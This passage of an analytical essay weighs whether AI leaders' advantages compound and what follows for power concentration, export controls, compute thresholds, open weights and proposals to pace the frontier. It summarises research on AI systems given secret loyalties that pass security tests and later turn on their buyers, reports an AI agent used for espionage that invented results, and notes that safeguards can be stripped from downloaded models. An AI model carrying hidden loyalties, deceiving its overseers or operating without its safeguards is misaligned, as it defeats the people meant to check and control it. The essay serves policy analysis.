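Still, the result matters for the 15 percent threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counted only the research done by AI and left out AI's ability to choose better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that this ability doubles every 4.6 ECI points, which raises the value of experimental compute by about 15 percent per point. Including it, they calculate that a fully automated company would be above the threshold for most plausible values of the other inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, the company would be above the threshold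 only in the more favorable half of cases, and in none if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. The leaders still employ thousands of people and use most of their research compute for experiments, so by this calculation too they haven't crossed the threshold.

### When an initial lead compounds

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a roughly 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that would be at least 42 points in a year. A six-month lead would then equal about 21 points instead of 7, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

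*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when a lead like that would turn into lasting economic dominance. It models a leading and a following bloc of countries that compete in AI ability, AI adoption, and computing infrastructure. A lead can compound if better AI speeds up AI research, wide use generates data that improves the models, or income from AI pays for more chips. The last of these is a larger version of the companies' revenue loop.

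In 40 to 60 percent of 4,000 runs, each using a different combination of assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening at the end. Self-improving AI contributed to 96 percent of those outcomes, and nearly all of the other 82 came through chips. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases with self-improvement took three years. If the two blocs start level, reaching that gap in 10 years requires the leader's income relative to the follower's to grow by a factor of about 1.6 every year.

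The share of runs depends on which assumptions are varied and how widely, so 40 to 60 percent isn't a forecast. The model also leaves out other countries and alliances. The split between causes is more informative because it shows how much the argument for dominance relies on the research loop.

The follower's chance of preventing dominance also depends on what drives the lead. In the simulations, slowing the leader's research and restricting its access to computing capacity prevented dominance in over 90 percent of the cases driven by chips or data, even when the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. The same response worked in only 12 percent of the cases driven by self-improving AI. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, because the gap was still small when they began.

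### What could keep the lead from growing

Even a company with a million AI researchers has to wait for its experiments to finish. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily research labor can replace experimental compute. In the baseline estimate, the two replace each other fairly easily. When Whitfill and Wu account for the size of frontier experiments, labor and compute become strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

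Those two answers imply very different gains in research output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on researchers and half on experimental compute, and the number of AI researchers then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 2, research output in a standard model rises 30-fold. At 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and a million times as many researchers would add almost nothing more. Better judgment about experiments would ease the bottleneck by getting more out of the same compute, so *TasteVal*'s trend matters more than the growth in agent hours.

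If experiments are the bottleneck, AI that does AI research doesn't set off runaway progress, but this doesn't help followers. The advantage goes to whoever has the most compute for experiments, and the leaders already have the most.

Research may also be hard to split up. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that standard models wrongly assume that each doubling of the number of virtual researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. In practice, someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, which could delay or prevent runaway progress.

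Easy gains also run out. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text, and they can't make those gains again. AI may speed up only part of the work. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute, overall efficiency at most doubles. By the lag formula, a twofold advantage gives a lead of about three months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a growth spurt and says spurts are likely, because AI is better at problems with tests that are quick and use few resources.

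The six-month example also assumed that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is unrealistic. If methods leak within three months, the lag can't stay much above three months plus the time it takes to train a model. Leaks limit the lag more reliably than they limit the leader's advantage. With r at 1.5, cutting the lag from six months to three reduces the leader's advantage after 2.5 years from 11-fold to 4-fold, but even a three-month lag eventually produces a very large advantage.

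A follower can also rent the leader's AI researchers. Any company that can pay for the experiments can afford Opus 5.5 at $282 an attempt, and GLM-5.3 is free to download. The leader then has an advantage only in the models it hasn't released and in the chips to run them. But a company that rents a model depends on the seller. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn dropped Claude Fable 5 from the test because it refused so many tasks. A leader that believed its lead was compounding would also have a strong reason not to release its best AI researcher.

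### The measurement that would decide

The most useful measurement would be r inside the leading companies, which compares how fast the compute needed for a fixed task is falling with how fast research effort is growing. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning how fast the compute requirement is falling would alone remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, while learning the five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

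Only the developers have the data needed to study this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish the compute behind their recent models and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. It also suggests an easy way to estimate how much compute limits research: ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse, since the answers would help rivals judge where to invest.

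Outsiders can watch the gap in ECI points as a cruder sign. If r were above 1 and methods still leaked, that gap would widen while the lag stayed at a few months. Epoch AI's average gap between open-weight models and the frontier has hardly changed since 2023. But runaway progress would show up first in unreleased models that the leaders use only for their own research.

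## What each outcome means for the concentration of power

Concentration in AI can mean that a few companies build the best models, that a few companies take most of the revenue, or that a few people hold political or military power. These don't always go together. Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models in 2024, and Meta gave them away because its income came from advertising. Moonshot had a popular model in July 2026 but had to turn subscribers away. A technical lead becomes a market lead only if customers will pay extra for the best model and the developer has enough chips to serve them.

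The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Akimitsu cites, argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political influence, which it can then use to protect its market. Korinek and Vipra add a concern specific to AI. If a model could do any mental work that people do, the market for models would be the whole economy, and whoever controlled the models would gain power far beyond business. That concern mostly disappears if AI stays a modest tool. They quote an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07 percent a year to growth over a decade, which would make market concentration a minor issue. Acemoglu made that estimate in 2024, before AI agents could work for hours unaided.

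A developer or government can also turn a lead in AI into power by using a model that nobody sells. Governments have power over developers too, so a company's lead can add as much to its government's power as to its own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic in June 2026 to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

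### If the leaders entrench

Most coups need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, so enough refusals can stop them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could remove this check and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or insiders at a company or in a government could use exclusive access to the strongest AI for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until nobody could resist them.

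AI can already replace some skilled staff. In 2025, Anthropic found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at only a few points. The AI also invented results, so people had to check them. Armies still depend on people who can refuse orders, and a coup without their help would need weapons that take orders from software and far more reliable AI than this.

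Only one of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe, exclusive access, depends on a lead at the frontier. If rivals are six months behind, insiders have about six months before anyone else can match them, and whether that is long enough depends on whether the lead compounds. A ruler who already commands an army needs only a model good enough to do the soldiers' and officials' jobs, and an old open-weight model might eventually be enough. The danger from secret loyalties depends more on market share. A company that supplies an entire army could do much more harm than one of five suppliers, which is why Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also want developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties and to share access to their strongest models with several outside groups.

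Entrenched developers would still depend on even more entrenched suppliers. According to Akimitsu, one company makes all the machines that print leading-edge chips, three supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory, and one country produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in electronics. These suppliers have power because they can cut off supply. Raising prices would matter little, because each input is a small share of the final cost. Antitrust authorities mostly can't act, since the suppliers are abroad or state-controlled. Developers would be just as dependent if followers caught up, because 20 equal developers would still need chips from the same machines.

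### If followers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues expect capable models to become as common as computers, which would spread power to individuals. But the same models could help individuals design biological weapons.

Until the gap closes, a few large developers have abilities that nobody else has. Gundlach and colleagues call this period the "governance window." Regulators then have only a few companies to watch, and trusted organizations can study powerful models and work out safety procedures before everyone has such models. But Gundlach and colleagues also note that the same period lets a small group accumulate power.

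The window closes because a fixed danger threshold behaves like a bounded measure. Suppose a model scores 1 if it can guide an untrained person through making a particular weapon and 0 if it can't. The leader reaches 1 first, and once the follower does too, the gap stays at zero. The follower's model is then dangerous as well, even if the leader is further ahead than ever on the ECI or on task length.

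The length of the window depends on which developers are improving and how fast. Suppose a leader and a fixed-budget follower have the same effective compute today, a dangerous ability takes 300 times that amount, and both improve at the rates Gundlach and colleagues assume.

| Case | Leader gets the ability after | Follower gets it after | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader multiplies its budget by 3.57 a year | 2.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
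| Leader multiplies its budget by 7.1 a year | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| As in the first row, but distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far | 2.2 years | 3.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Leader also keeps its budget fixed | 4.2 years | 4.2 years | None |

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded organization could gain time for research by investing very heavily. In the second row, the window is almost six months longer, but only because the leader gets the ability earlier, while the follower gets it on the same date as before. Heavy investment therefore gives the leader more time to study a dangerous model but doesn't delay the date when the danger becomes widespread. If the follower can distill the leader's model, that date comes sooner.

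The level of hacking ability that counts as dangerous rises as defenders improve, because an attack that works against today's software may fail once companies have repaired the flaws it uses. Defenses against biological threats improve more slowly, since people can't update their immune systems like software, and vaccines and treatments take time. The window is therefore most useful in areas where defenders can use it to strengthen their defenses.

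### If abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

This outcome combines the problems of the other two. A few developers always have capabilities that nobody else can match, and anyone can get the capabilities those developers had several months earlier. Heim and Pilz argue that regulators therefore need to both watch the leaders and prepare for their capabilities to spread. Leading developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, tell governments what they find, and protect the models from theft. Governments should use the time before others catch up to prepare.

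The leaders can help by using their newest models for defense, for example to find flaws in widely used software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Anthropic did something like this when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. Selective release also gives the developer power, because it decides whose systems get protected first. Where attackers have a lasting advantage, Heim and Pilz think governments may have to slow the spread of advanced capabilities, for example by restricting access to compute.

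The spread of hacking ability is already testing this approach. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House Select Committee on China in November. The chairmen cite the ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to build complete attacks and conclude that nobody can safely assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate that the same model is six to seven months behind doesn't contradict this, because a model can cross one dangerous threshold quickly and still trail on the average of many tests. For anyone protecting a bank, when attackers cross that threshold matters more than the average lag.

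Attackers don't need frontier models, either. The report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public accounts, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, which CAISI had placed eight months behind the leaders that spring. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, according to the report.

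### What chip controls and compute thresholds assume

Supporters of chip export controls sometimes describe them as a way to buy time and sometimes as a way to keep a country permanently behind, which is a different claim. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the lag formula implies that a control that halves a follower's compute once adds about three months to its lag, and one that cuts it to a tenth adds ten months. After that the lag stops growing. A control that stops the follower's compute from growing is much stronger, because the lag then lengthens every year.

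Even that isn't a ceiling on any particular ability. A developer that could never get another chip but learned every new method, so that its effective compute grew 2.8-fold a year, would reach the dangerous ability in the table after about five and a half years. Controls can therefore keep a rival behind in contests where rank decides the winner, such as war, but can only delay its access to a fixed ability. The House Select Committee on China seems to have accepted part of this. According to CyberScoop, its earlier report on DeepSeek urged the US to strengthen export controls while preparing for a future in which they fail.

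A delay is still worth having if someone uses it. Three months is enough to repair a lot of software but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The case for controls is stronger when it rests on a plan for using the delay than when it rests on the hope that the other side will give up.

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which Gundlach and colleagues give as 10^26 FLOP for the US and 10^25 for the EU. Compute thresholds are useful because regulators can estimate compute before training starts, and the most dangerous new abilities usually appear first in the largest runs. But as algorithms improve, models below the threshold gain abilities that once required more compute. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a model as good as today's 10^26 FLOP model will need less than 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years. At Ho and colleagues' central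 rate of sixfold, this will happen in about 15 months.

This has already happened, if Epoch AI's estimates are roughly right. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on the ECI but falls below both thresholds, while Grok 4's training used five times the compute of the US threshold. At the recent rate of hardware progress, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run also falls by about a third a year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more developers, even as it covers fewer of the abilities it was meant to catch.

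Lowering the threshold every year would fix the second problem but make the first much worse, since regulators would soon be supervising universities and small companies. Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead, which would mean controlling the publication of ideas. Fogelson and colleagues mention enforcement built into the hardware, but say it would take substantial new technology and political will. They add that the right policy depends on the ability, since rules that cover only a few companies can't contain an ability that spreads beyond them.

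### Open models and limits on release

Competition policy is meant to spread AI, while safety policy is often meant to hold some of it back. Korinek and Vipra argue for spreading it. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so consumers benefit most when it is free, and other companies can then adapt and improve it. They see measures against excessive concentration as a way to limit political power as well as lower prices. They also accept that releasing very capable models could carry safety risks.

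The House committees' investigation shows how hard it is to have both. According to the companies' accounts in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, including one that powers an assistant handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. They use these models because they are cheap, good enough and easy to adapt, and the committees agree that no American developer offers the same combination.

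The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. They say models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also expect the terms of access to get worse. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

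The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, and the committees themselves say that running models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which is disruptive but doesn't require a national program. The stronger worry, which the report lists among its findings, is behavior that ordinary tests might miss. A hidden flaw in a widely used model would be a small-scale version of the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe.

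The committees' main remedy is an American alternative to Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined whether US strategy keeps American companies from having to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American open-weight models would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but they would not address the other danger in the Select Committee's report, that anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and nobody can take the model back.

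Countries without a frontier developer see open weights as protection against losing access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a backup. They don't think most countries can afford to train frontier models themselves, since two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Limits on releasing weights would protect these countries from some attackers but leave them more dependent on the United States and China.

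Sharing access with a limited group is a possible compromise, though someone would have to choose the group. Several governments, auditors and research institutions could use a leader's best model without anyone downloading it. That would keep the model away from the public while weakening the leader's exclusive access, which is the part of the coup argument that a lead makes worse.

### The dispute over pacing the frontier

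*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would slow the leading developers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI is passing human ability in one field after another too quickly for safety work to keep up. His plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

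Other leaders made similar appeals on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep people in control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry's largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The reasoning, as in the case for entrenchment, is that a large developer with one family of models can spread the fixed cost of compliance over many customers, while a company with many small custom models can't. If assessments and audits cost $5 million per model, they would add 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run and double the cost of a $5 million one.

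The strength of this argument depends on which models the law covers. Amodei describes it as legislation for frontier AI, and a law that exempted models below the frontier would spare most of the companies Sacks has in mind. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would exempt models like those that worry the House committees.

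The plan's audits burden small developers most, while the 60-to-90-day wait mostly burdens whoever has the best model, since the leader has the most to gain from using it for research. That is hard to explain as simple self-interest by Anthropic. But if every American developer waited equally, their order would stay the same, and a company in front might be happy with that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's first essay in September, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race.

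*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, and that he has told the companies to slow down themselves if they are worried. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says that fear of AI "is becoming a panic." Because liability doesn't require developers to get permission, it burdens newcomers less and gives the government less power over who may build AI. But it applies only after the harm is done. No company could pay for a catastrophe, and American courts have little power over a Chinese developer whose model someone downloaded for free.

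Giving the government authority to block models would move power from companies to the state. People who fear a coup by the head of an AI company may welcome that, but Davidson and colleagues also worry about coups by heads of government. The evaluators and auditors in Amodei's plan would help if they reported to more than one body, because more people would know what the strongest models can do and who is using them.

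Critics on the other side think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Most measured lags are between three and eight months, so if the frontier stood still for a year while Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would be gone. Amodei wants to protect the lead by holding firm on export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, followed by an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland would want the US to resume as slowly as it could without losing.
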